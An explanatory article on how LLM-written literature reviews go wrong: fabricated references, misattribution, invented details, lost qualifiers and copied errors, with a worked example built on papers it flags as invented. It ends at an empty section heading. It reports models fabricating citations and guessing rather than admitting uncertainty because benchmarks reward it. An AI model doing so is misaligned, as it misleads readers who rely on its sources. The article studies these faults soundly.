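# Factual errors in literature reviews written by language models: how they arise, how they are found and how to measure them

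## What a machine-written literature review is and when a statement in it is wrong

A literature review surveys the published research on a question. Its author finds the relevant papers, reads them and reports what they contain, with citations so that readers can look up each statement. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write such reviews on request. A machine-written review has the usual headings, prose and list of references, and a reader cannot tell from its appearance whether its statements are right.

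### Memory, retrieval and deep research

In the oldest method, the user types in a topic and the model writes both the text and the reference list from what it learned in training, without opening any papers. Tang, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, tested five models of that year this way. They gave each model the title, keywords and abstract of a published review and asked for about 1,000 words on the topic with ten references. This method produces many references to papers that do not exist. In an early test of two models that are now long out of date, Walters and Wilder looked up 636 references from short machine-written reviews. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were invented, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

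Most systems built for writing literature reviews now give the model documents to read. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks passages from a collection of papers, and the model receives them as input when it writes its answer. OpenScholar, for example, searches 45 million open-access papers. Users can also upload PDFs themselves instead of using a search. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with traceable evidence and counted 126 approaches that use outside documents and 25 that rely on what the model learned in training.

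A deep research system searches in rounds, using what it finds in one round to shape the queries for the next. It consists of one or more agents, which are models that choose their own next step, such as running a search or opening a page. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a design with four roles. An orchestrator splits the user's question into tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Readers go through the documents in parallel and extract the relevant evidence. An aggregator merges their extracts into a short report on each task. The orchestrator then checks what is missing and either issues more tasks or has a writer compose the final text. OpenAI launched a product of this kind in February 2025 and promised, in *Introducing deep research* (2025), a report from hundreds of online sources in tens of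 minutes. Anthropic's Research feature has a similar design, in which a lead agent starts several sub-agents to search at the same time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

### One sentence from search to citation

A single sentence is easiest to trace through Ai2 Scholar QA, a free system from the Allen Institute for AI, because Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) published its whole pipeline in *Ai2 Scholar QA*. Suppose a user asks which public datasets exist for detecting pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, and a paper by an invented author, Holm, contains the sentence "Our dataset comprises 12,000 images from three hospitals."

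First, a model rewrites the question as keywords for searching abstracts and as a phrase for searching the body of papers. The system then fetches up to 20 abstracts and 256 snippets. A snippet has at most 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the system gets a paragraph or two of Holm's paper. A ranking program scores every passage for relevance to the question and keeps the best 50.

The model reads and takes notes in a single step. It receives Holm's abstract and the passages kept after ranking, and copies word for word whatever helps answer the question. Holm's sentence about the 12,000 images becomes a note. If Holm mentioned elsewhere that a third of the images show adults, the notes can include that only if another kept passage contains it.

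Next the model writes an outline and assigns the notes to its sections. It drafts one section at a time, using the notes for that section, the question and the sections it has already written. It writes "Holm's dataset contains 12,000 images from three hospitals" and adds a citation, because its instructions require a source for each claim. The reader can click on the citation and often see the excerpt it refers to.

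The model in this pipeline may cite a paper mentioned in one of its notes, even though it has only that paper's abstract. When no note fits a planned section, the model writes the section from memory and labels it "LLM Memory", so a review from a retrieval system can still contain sentences that are not based on any document. Singh and colleagues first restricted the model to its notes, but it then failed to answer whenever the search returned poor passages.

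In a deep research system, the sentence goes through more steps. In the design of Câmara and colleagues, the readers tag each extract with an identifier computed from its source's web address, the aggregator keeps the tag while it merges extracts, and the writer turns the tags into a bibliography. By then two models have reworked Holm's sentence. The tag still shows which document the extract came from, but not whether the wording still agrees with it. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a guide updated in September 2026, therefore tells users to review the underlying sources even though the report cites them.

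Other systems add citations at the end. The architecture in *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) has a separate agent that goes through the findings after the research and attributes each claim to a source. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards, using models that are small by today's standards. Citing afterwards generally found more of the correct sources, but the two methods did about equally well on scientific papers.

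### Faithful, true, both or neither

A claim is a checkable statement in the review, usually a sentence or part of one. For example, "Holm's dataset contains 12,000 images from three hospitals" contains two claims, one about the number of images and one about where they came from. Some evaluators, such as Singh and colleagues, simplify by counting every sentence as one claim. The source is the paper cited for the claim.

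A claim can be wrong in two ways. It is unfaithful if its source does not support it, and false if the best available evidence contradicts it, whatever the source contains. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. A model's summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London correctly placed the election in 2016, although the article did not give the year. But over 90% of the material that the models added from outside the articles was wrong.

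Researchers agree less on the terms than on the idea. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) follows the same usage but notes that other researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely, to mean either that a text is untrue or that it departs from its input. *FaithBench* (2024) gives an example where the two meanings differ. If the input passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is true, but it is a hallucination in the second sense.

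Holm's paper can give an example of each of the four combinations. Suppose Holm miscounted and the files contain only 10,000 images, but they do come from three hospitals.

| Claim in the review, citing Holm | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset contains 12,000 images. | Yes | No, Holm miscounted |
| The dataset contains 10,000 images. | No, Holm wrote 12,000 | Yes |
| The images come from three hospitals. | Yes | Yes |
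| The images come from eight hospitals. | No | No |

Someone who checks the review only against Holm's paper will accept the figure of 12,000 and reject 10,000. To find Holm's mistake, the checker needs other evidence, such as a recount or a later paper. Whether a statement is wrong also depends on its wording. "Holm reports 12,000 images" is true even though the count is wrong, because it is a claim about what Holm wrote.

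Standards differ on how closely a source must support a claim. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an automated judge to count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially implies, every factual claim in it. The sentence may paraphrase the source but not add to it, and the judge must fail it when in doubt. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, allow a middle grade for a statement with a minor error that leaves its purpose intact. Under both standards, a claim is unsupported if the source never mentions the matter.

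### A wrong reference and a wrong account of a paper

A statement can be checked for faithfulness only if its source exists. A reference entry gives the authors, title, journal, year and pages of a paper, and any of these can be wrong. A misspelled name is a nuisance, but a fabricated reference is an entry for a paper that does not exist, and it can look entirely normal. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how models put such entries together. They may pair a real journal with a title it never published, combine surnames from the right field that never appeared together on a paper, or nearly repeat a real title. Even models with web search made up between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

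In a miscitation, the paper is real and its reference entry may be correct, but the paper does not support the claim. For instance, the model may have credited a method to the wrong paper or added a number that the paper does not contain. Medical researchers have studied the same fault in human writing for decades and call it a quotation error, as opposed to a citation error, which is a mistake in the entry. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) puts the human error rate at about one quotation in six and repeats two examples from an early study. One article referred to "42 patients" where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the sources it cited did not mention the syndrome.

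A program can check thousands of references by looking each one up. Tang and colleagues searched an academic database for each reference and accepted it as real if the title matched a listed paper's by at least 80% and one other detail agreed. If the title was wrong, at least three of the six other details had to agree. *CiteCheck* (2026), a tool for the same job, states that this step comes before any check of the claims.

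No database lists everything that a paper does and does not support, so the checker has to obtain the full text, find the relevant passage and know enough about the subject to notice an error such as confusing abscesses with patients. Confirming that a claim appears nowhere in the paper requires reading all of it. Zhang and Abernethy write that quotation errors are slow to detect and that finding them often requires a specialist. These errors also arouse less suspicion, because a reference that leads to a real paper on the right topic is reassuring. Long before language models, F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned doctors that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility", a warning quoted at the start of Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017).

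The two kinds of error can overlap. If the numbering of a reference list is off by one, every claim points to the wrong paper even though every entry in the list is correct.

### Fluency, entailment and agreement

Fluency is how well a text reads, regardless of whether it is true. Schreieder and colleagues use the word for naturalness and correct grammar, and list coherence, the logical flow of ideas, separately. For judging a review, it is convenient to count both as fluency. Both can be assessed without checking the sources. Perplexity, a common automatic measure of fluency, is lower when a language model assigns a higher probability to each successive word, so a false statement that reads smoothly can score very well. The summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined were fluent and on topic, including one that called Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

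Automated checks of faithfulness often use an entailment test, in which a program determines whether a claim must be true if a given passage is true. Entailment can hold in one direction only. For example, "three hospitals" entails "more than one hospital", but the reverse is not true. The test assumes that the passage is correct, so Holm's 12,000 images pass and the correct figure of 10,000 fails. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores matched human judgements of faithfulness more closely than the standard scores did, which measure how closely a summary resembles one written by a person.

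Human judgements need a check of their own, since two readers may disagree about the same claim. Cohen's kappa is a statistic for how far two judges agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all claims are right. Suppose two readers each approve 90% of the claims in a review. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Across seven studies of quotation errors that reported kappa, Baethge and Jergas found an average of 0.73, which they read as good agreement. The two librarians who checked citations for Saxena and colleagues reached 0.873. A high kappa does not prove that the readers are right, because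 two readers who misunderstand a paper in the same way also agree.

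## The kinds of error and how to tell them apart

A reader who knows the field can spot some errors in a review unaided, but others show only when the reader opens the cited paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) sorted planted citation errors into these two kinds, 45 in astrophysics papers and 45 in machine learning papers. An expert could tell without looking anything up that a well-known method was credited to the wrong paper, but needed the source to catch a changed number or a dropped condition. Three AI reviewers that could not open the sources caught 47.4% of the planted errors in machine learning and 16.7% in astrophysics. The mix of errors differed between the two fields, but this accounted for only part of the gap.

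A checker can find some errors only by comparing several papers, so a practical way to sort errors is by what the checker has to look at, starting with the reference itself.

### False references

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references that the detection company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari used five classes:

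- Total fabrication (66 references): no element matches a real work.
- Partial attribute corruption (27): real and invented elements are mixed.
- Identifier hijacking (4): the link or identifier works but leads to a different paper.
- Placeholder (2): the model left a blank unfilled, such as "Firstname Lastname".
- Semantic hallucination (1): the title suits the field, but no such paper exists.

The classes overlap. Ansari, who coded all the references alone, gave 63 of them the last label as a secondary code. The second class also includes some papers that exist. One entry names a real paper on testing how models reason but gives the wrong authors, conference and year, so it is strictly a faulty entry rather than a fabricated reference.

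A failed search does not prove that a reference is fabricated, so *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* has a third label, "unresolved", for partial matches. When the researchers looked up 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unresolved. For a dead link, the checker can look for an archived copy, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* did. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research system had an archived copy, so those pages had once existed.

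### Errors that a search of the cited paper reveals

**Misattribution** is crediting a method, finding or quotation to the wrong paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a report by a deep research system. The report stated that in 2024 the PILLAR trial found that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The press release it cited mentions neither the trial nor the figure, and the trial was due to run until December 2025. Other studies have reported similar preferences.

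A misattribution is most easily confused with an invented detail. To tell them apart, the checker searches the cited paper for the finding and, if it is missing, looks for it in other papers. The claim is a misattribution if another paper contains the finding, and an invented detail if none does.

Sometimes the model has the right paper but names a method the paper didn't use. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, gave the full text of their own unpublished paper to five models and asked each for an abstract. They found eight errors in the five abstracts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the study measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, when it had used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced FaStFact, a fact-checking method, with "FactCheck", a different tool. Both wrong names belong to real methods, so a reader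 has no reason to suspect them.

**An invented detail** is a specific that the source does not contain, such as a number, dataset or procedure. In the same test, Qwen3.5 wrote that the gap between human and model summaries was largest on a method called SAFE, at "0.08 to 0.13". The paper gives a range of 0.04 to 0.13 across four methods and no separate range for SAFE. The checker has to search the whole paper, including tables and appendices, and should also try to calculate the detail from numbers the paper gives. An invented number is easy to confuse with a wrong one. It is wrong rather than invented if the paper reports a different value for the same quantity.

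When a model is given the paper, it may misread the text more often than it invents information. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* tested models with set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Errors were infrequent, came largely from smaller models, and were mostly misreadings of the text.

**A wrong number or direction** contradicts a result that the source does report. Claude's abstract attributed eight linguistic metrics to Liu and colleagues instead of seven, and GPT-5.4's named the wrong model as closest to human performance. The checker finds the matching result in the paper and compares the value, unit, comparison group and sign. A change of unit can hide an error. In an example that Huang and colleagues constructed, "about one ARG [antibiotic resistance gene] per 1,000 bacterial cells" became one in every 300,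 roughly tripling the frequency.

A claim can misstate its source even when the number matches. Another report in *DeepFact* claimed that positive emotions were associated with higher engagement among language learners (r = 0.798) and that negative emotions reduced participation. The correlation was in the study, but it was for a single measure of emotions that did not separate positive from negative.

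Models can also misread results that show no effect. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 sometimes confused evidence that a treatment has no benefit with a lack of evidence either way. The model also took the words "no significant" to mean a negative result when the result was positive. Such errors resemble lost qualifiers, but a wrong direction contradicts the source, while a lost qualifier keeps the direction and makes the result too broad or too firm.

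**An altered quotation** is text in quotation marks whose wording differs from the source. Suppose a review quotes Holm as writing "Our dataset comprises 12,000 paediatric images from three hospitals", but Holm's sentence does not contain the word "paediatric". Searching the paper for the exact quotation will reveal the change, provided the checker allows for line breaks and marked omissions. This error is most easily confused with an invented detail, which is what "paediatric" would be if the review had not used quotation marks. Inside quotation marks, even a fair paraphrase is an error, because the author did not write those words. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also treats quoted text that is missing from the cited page as a separate kind of failure, but leaves measuring it to later work.

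### Lost qualifiers and overgeneralisation

A claim overgeneralises when it applies a result to more people, conditions or times than the source does, or is worded more firmly. In one medical abstract, the conclusion was that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omits the doses, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and adds the word "safe".

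This example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, who collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles. In the conclusions of each original and each summary, the researchers looked for three features:

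- a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense instead of the past
- a recommendation to act

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralised when it introduced such a feature and the original had none. When asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralised in 14% of its summaries, DeepSeek in 29%, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and LLaMA 3.3 70B in 71%. When the prompt also told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, Claude's rate fell to 8%, but DeepSeek's rose to 67%, ChatGPT-4o's to 61% and LLaMA's to 73%. The researchers also compared summaries of full articles by three of the models with experts' summaries of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

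These percentages do not measure how many summaries were misleading, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether each generalisation was justified. Under their rules, changing "was associated" to "is associated" can be enough to count as a generalisation. How much harm an unquantified statement does depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Generics in science communication* that lay people, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently.

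The models in that test are now old, but Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer ones for a related fault, changing how certain a finding sounds. When the models rewrote single-sentence findings as news, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Claude and Gemini raised the certainty more often than they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it.

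Belem and colleagues also had five models, mostly smaller ones, rework 500 whole abstracts, including in a summarising task meant to resemble a literature review. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Another model judged the certainty in all these tests, and the researchers had not yet checked its judgements of whole abstracts against human ones.

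The two studies had different results when the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, was set to zero. Peters and Chin-Yee found much less overgeneralisation, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty helped in Belem and colleagues' study, although about 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty. The studies measured different things in different models, so neither a temperature setting nor an instruction can replace checking the text.

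For that check, it helps to mark the population, dose, duration, comparison and hedges in the source and see which also appear in the review. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists questions for part of this check, such as whether a summary omits "may" or "suggests", or presents a hypothesis as established fact. The checker should read the paper's discussion as well as its abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) suggests that models working from abstracts alone may sound too certain, though it tested one model on a few journals from a single publisher.

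Overgeneralisation is most easily confused with false consensus, which also makes a claim too broad, but in a different way.

### Errors that involve several papers

**Merged papers.** A review can combine results from two papers into a claim that neither supports. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that the method KnowPO outperforms the method CTPC, when no study has compared them directly. To find such an error, the checker splits the claim into parts, matches each part to a source and then checks whether any source supports the link between them. A review can report two results side by side with a citation for each, but ranking them requires a direct comparison, or at least an explanation of why the results are comparable. This error looks like misattribution, but each result may be credited to the right paper, with only the link between them unsupported.

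**False consensus** presents the view of one or a few papers as the view of the field. It differs from overgeneralisation, which extends a finding to more cases. A report in *DeepFact* called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects in changing conditions. The expert who checked the claim found recent surveys that acknowledged the method's strengths, but older methods were still widely regarded as the best available. The verdict was "inconclusive", because no survey established or refuted the claim. Besides reading the cited paper, a checker has to count the independent sources behind such a claim and look for a recent survey or for papers that disagree.

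**A copied error** is a false claim that the model took from the literature. One report included the claim that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts. Its source, a paper by Wu and colleagues, described an earlier paper that way, but the earlier paper had used existing models as judges and had not trained any for the purpose. The claim matched its source but was false, and the automated checker that Huang and colleagues built accepted it. Copied errors are easily mistaken for correct claims, so whenever a source describes someone else's work, the checker should open that work too.

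A model can also pick up a slant from the literature. Medical researchers use "spin" for wording that makes a trial's results look better than the data show. In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), models read pairs of abstracts with and without spin, and the spin affected their interpretation of the results more than it affected human experts' interpretation. False references can spread in the same way. Ansari found one of the false NeurIPS references in the first version of another preprint and suspects that a model learned it there. Later versions of that preprint corrected the reference.

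### Published classifications

Huang and colleagues list 22 kinds of error, grouped by the stage of research at which they arise. Collection errors occur while the system gathers evidence, analysis errors while it interprets the evidence, and generalisation errors while it draws conclusions. They used the list to plant errors in a test of expert readers. The table matches Huang's categories, and the labels Liu and colleagues gave the eight errors in the model-written abstracts, to the classes above.

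| Class | Closest categories in Huang and colleagues | Labels in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Mis-sourced evidence, semantic or entity swap | Metric misattribution, name substitution, terminology substitution |
| Invented detail | Fabricated source | Fabricated quantification, unsupported specificity |
| Wrong number or direction | Numeric distortion | Numerical error, finding inversion (twice) |
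| Altered quotation | Fabricated source, which includes invented quotes | None |
| Lost qualifier or overgeneralisation | Conditional collapse, over-scope leap, hyperbolic statement, causal projection | None |
| Merged papers | Cross-study conflation, over-aggregation | None |
| False consensus | Single-study certainty, cherry-picked synthesis | None |
| Copied error | None | None |

The stages help someone repairing a system know where to look, but they are less useful to a checker, who sees only the finished text. For example, the PILLAR claim counts as a collection error, but the model could equally have found the right study and confused the names while writing. Huang and colleagues also include faults that no single sentence reveals, such as leaving out contrary evidence or relying on outdated papers. To find those, the checker has to search the literature independently of the review.

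All eight errors in Liu and colleagues fall into the first three classes. Each abstract had only one source, so the models could not merge papers or misreport a consensus among them. FRANK, a classification that Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2021 for machine-written summaries of news articles, also has no category for errors that arise from combining papers. It sorts errors mainly by the part of the text that is wrong, such as the person or thing named, what happened, the time or place, or the link between two sentences. It has separate categories for information not in the article and for sentences too ungrammatical to understand. These categories still suit a summary of one paper, although current models seldom write ungrammatical sentences.

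### How serious an error is

The class of an error does not determine how much harm it does. Claude wrote that there were eight metrics instead of seven, which would mislead almost nobody. But Gemini's abstract also inverted a finding, which would leave a reader believing the opposite of the result. It stated that models inflate their own scores mainly for informativeness and faithfulness, when the paper had found this for coherence and conciseness.

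A simple scale asks whether the reader would draw a wrong conclusion, and about what:

- **Minor:** the claim is wrong, but the reader would draw the same conclusion from the correct version.
- **Major:** the reader would draw a wrong conclusion about the cited work.
- **Critical:** the reader would draw a wrong conclusion about the question that the review is meant to answer.

A checker has to know how much depends on a claim to tell whether an error in it is major or critical. Huang and colleagues rate a claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the report's main conclusion would fail without it). An error in a claim rated 4 or 5 may be critical.

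### A coded passage

Suppose a review asks which computer programs are ready to detect pneumonia in schoolchildren, and cites three invented papers. Their abstracts read:

- **Okafor:** "We trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. In tests on children under five at two hospitals, it detected 91% of cases."
- **Lindqvist:** "Radiologists read the X-rays of 400 children with and without Okafor's program. They missed 6% of pneumonia cases with it and 10% without it. Reading time did not differ significantly. The program may help trainees most."
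- **Marsh:** "We present a method that shades the part of an X-ray behind a program's decision. Of 30 radiologists surveyed, 18 found the shading useful. Okafor tested an earlier program on children of all ages."

The review contains this passage:

> Okafor's program detects 91% of pneumonia cases in children (Okafor). Radiologists who used it missed 6% of cases instead of 10% and worked faster (Lindqvist). Radiologists agree that the shading method Lindqvist introduced is useful (Marsh). Okafor tested the program on children of all ages (Marsh), and the results suggest that it helps trainees most (Lindqvist).

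| Claim | Evidence | Code | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. The program detects 91% of cases. | Okafor reports 91%. | Faithful | – |
| 1b. This holds for children in general. | Okafor tested children under five. | Lost qualifier | Critical |
| 2a. Radiologists missed 6% instead of 10%. | Lindqvist reports both figures. | Faithful | – |
| 2b. They worked faster. | Lindqvist found no significant difference. | Wrong direction | Major |
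| 3a. Lindqvist introduced the shading method. | Marsh introduced it. | Misattribution | Minor |
| 3b. Radiologists agree that it is useful. | In one survey, 18 of 30 found it useful. | False consensus | Major |
| 4a. Okafor tested children of all ages. | Marsh's abstract agrees, but Okafor's does not. | Copied error | Critical |
| 4b. The results suggest that it helps trainees most. | Lindqvist wrote that it "may" do so. | Borderline | Minor, if an error |

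Claims 1b and 4a are critical because the review is about schoolchildren, and Okafor tested none. They also reinforce each other, because a reader who wonders about the ages in the first sentence will be reassured by the fourth. Claim 4a matches its citation, so a checker will catch the error only by going back to Okafor.

The table codes claims rather than sentences. Huang and colleagues judge a whole sentence by its worst part, so all four sentences would fail under their rule, even though the figures in 1a and 2a are correct.

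Checkers could disagree about claim 4b. A lenient checker would pass it because both "may help" and "suggest that it helps" leave the matter open. A stricter one would object that "the results suggest" implies data on trainees, and Lindqvist's abstract reports none. Such disagreement is normal. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement.

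The full paper may settle the question. If Lindqvist compared trainees with experienced radiologists and the trainees gained more, the claim is faithful. If the remark about trainees is only speculation, the review has left out a qualifier. That error would be minor here, because the review is about schoolchildren, but critical in a review of how to train radiologists. If the full text is unavailable, the checker should record the claim as borderline, note both readings and have a second person code it without seeing the first verdict.

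## How the errors arise, from search to finished text

An error can enter a review at any step, whether the model is writing from memory, reading part of a paper, merging notes from several papers or attaching a citation. Causes are easier to suggest than to confirm, and the strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one part of a system and see whether the errors change too. Many published explanations rely on correlations instead. For example, models make more errors about obscure papers, but that could be because they remember those papers poorly or because the papers are harder to find by search.

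### Guessing from memory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning". Each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT came closest, with the right university and a date one year off, but it gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

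Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows a pattern. Other facts, such as a person's birthday, are arbitrary, and the model can learn them only if they appear in that text. The page numbers of a journal article are also arbitrary.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also produce false ones. Its rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at telling them apart. For arbitrary facts they derive a simpler bound:

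error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text − small corrections

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many others do not appear at all, and a model that answers questions about the missing facts can only guess. The corrections to the 20% figure are small if there are many possible wrong answers, the training text is large and the model's probabilities match how often things really occur.

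A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know", but models seldom do so, even after developers have trained them further to be useful and accurate. The second part of the explanation is that most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models, reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would therefore average 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know".

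They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the same 30% guess has an expected score of −6. (For a threshold of 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, although its formula yields 3. A review that repeated the 2 would contain a copied error.)

The mathematics holds under its assumptions, one of which is that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing earns a higher score under current grading, but they did not retrain a model under different scoring rules, so their work does not show how much of the guessing in real models comes from grading. They also point out that search does not remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty when a search finds nothing useful.

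A comparison of search tools in cardiology fits this account. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for references on four topics in the treatment of heart failure with pacemakers. When they requested ten references at a time, none were fabricated. They then asked for as many clinical studies as a published systematic review of each topic had included, which meant lists of 11 to 22 items. Ten of the 59 references (17%) were fabricated, all of them after the 11th item in their list.

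Nine of the ten fabricated references were in the longest list, which covered a broad and fairly new topic. The published review of that topic had found 22 studies, so enough papers existed to fill the list. This does not fit Di Febo and colleagues' suggestion that ChatGPT fabricates references when a user requests more than the literature contains. The shortage can only have been in what ChatGPT found or remembered. Length alone does not explain the pattern either, since a list of 14 on an established topic had no fabricated references, while a list of 12 on a newer one had a fabricated reference in last place. The researchers ran each prompt once and did not vary length and topic separately, so readers cannot tell from the study which matters more.

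### Why rare and recent papers fare worse

If models guess at facts they have seldom seen, they should do better with famous papers than with obscure ones. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested this on computer science papers with GPT-4.1. References to more highly cited papers were more accurate, and above about 1,000 citations the model reproduced references almost word for word. The instructions did not allow the model to answer "I don't know", which probably increased the number of fabricated references. Citation counts are also only a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training text, which outsiders cannot count. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 100 references from the same model, mentions a larger test in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also fabricated references.

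Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested whether web search makes up for language models' poor recall of references. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and one or two author names for each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They asked for a complete reference in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. All three models could search the web and did so for 97.4% of the papers. The researchers then compared nine fields, such as the year and the journal, with publishers' records.

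| Papers | All fields correct or matching, on average | First author | Page numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (2010–2022) | 92.7% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Rarely cited (2015–2025) | 82.0% | 90.4% | 74.9% |
| Recent (2025–2026) | 65.0% | 79.8% | 41.4% |

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Most of the errors were omissions. Across all papers, the models left out 10.1% of the fields and made up 1.8%. They almost never confused one paper with another, and only 14 of the 1,372 faulty references included three or more details from a different work.

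Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they search. They think a model often finds the right paper but then writes the reference from memory instead of copying it. Their data are consistent with this but do not prove it, because the search tools do not show whether a model copied a detail or remembered it.

Search engines may also be slow to list new papers. GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, before any of the 2025 or 2026 AI papers appeared, so memory cannot explain why it got 59.7% of the fields right for the 2025 papers but only 34.6% for the 2026 ones. A delay in listing new papers could explain the drop. Claude's accuracy fell by 38.7 points between popular and recent papers and Gemini's by only 9.7, which suggests that the quality of the search matters a great deal. The overall gap of 27.7 points across the three models therefore combines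 the effects of memory and search, in unknown proportions.

The researchers also tried to correct the references by looking up each paper in databases of publishers' records and giving the model both its own reference and the official one to reconcile. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5% of fields, and the share of references without any error rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong. When GPT-5 and Claude had to do the lookup and the writing in one step, their references improved less, and 4.8% of the correct fields became wrong.

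Part of the answer key came from the same service as the official records, which could have inflated the gain. But in the three subjects where the researchers had also consulted independent databases, the gain was slightly larger than overall. The experiment shows that a good record prevents many errors and that models handle the record better when they do not have to search at the same time. It does not show where the original errors came from.

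These findings concern reference entries, where an error is often harmless. A model that fills in a page number from memory may do the same with a sample size or a result, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not test that.

### Reading only part of a paper

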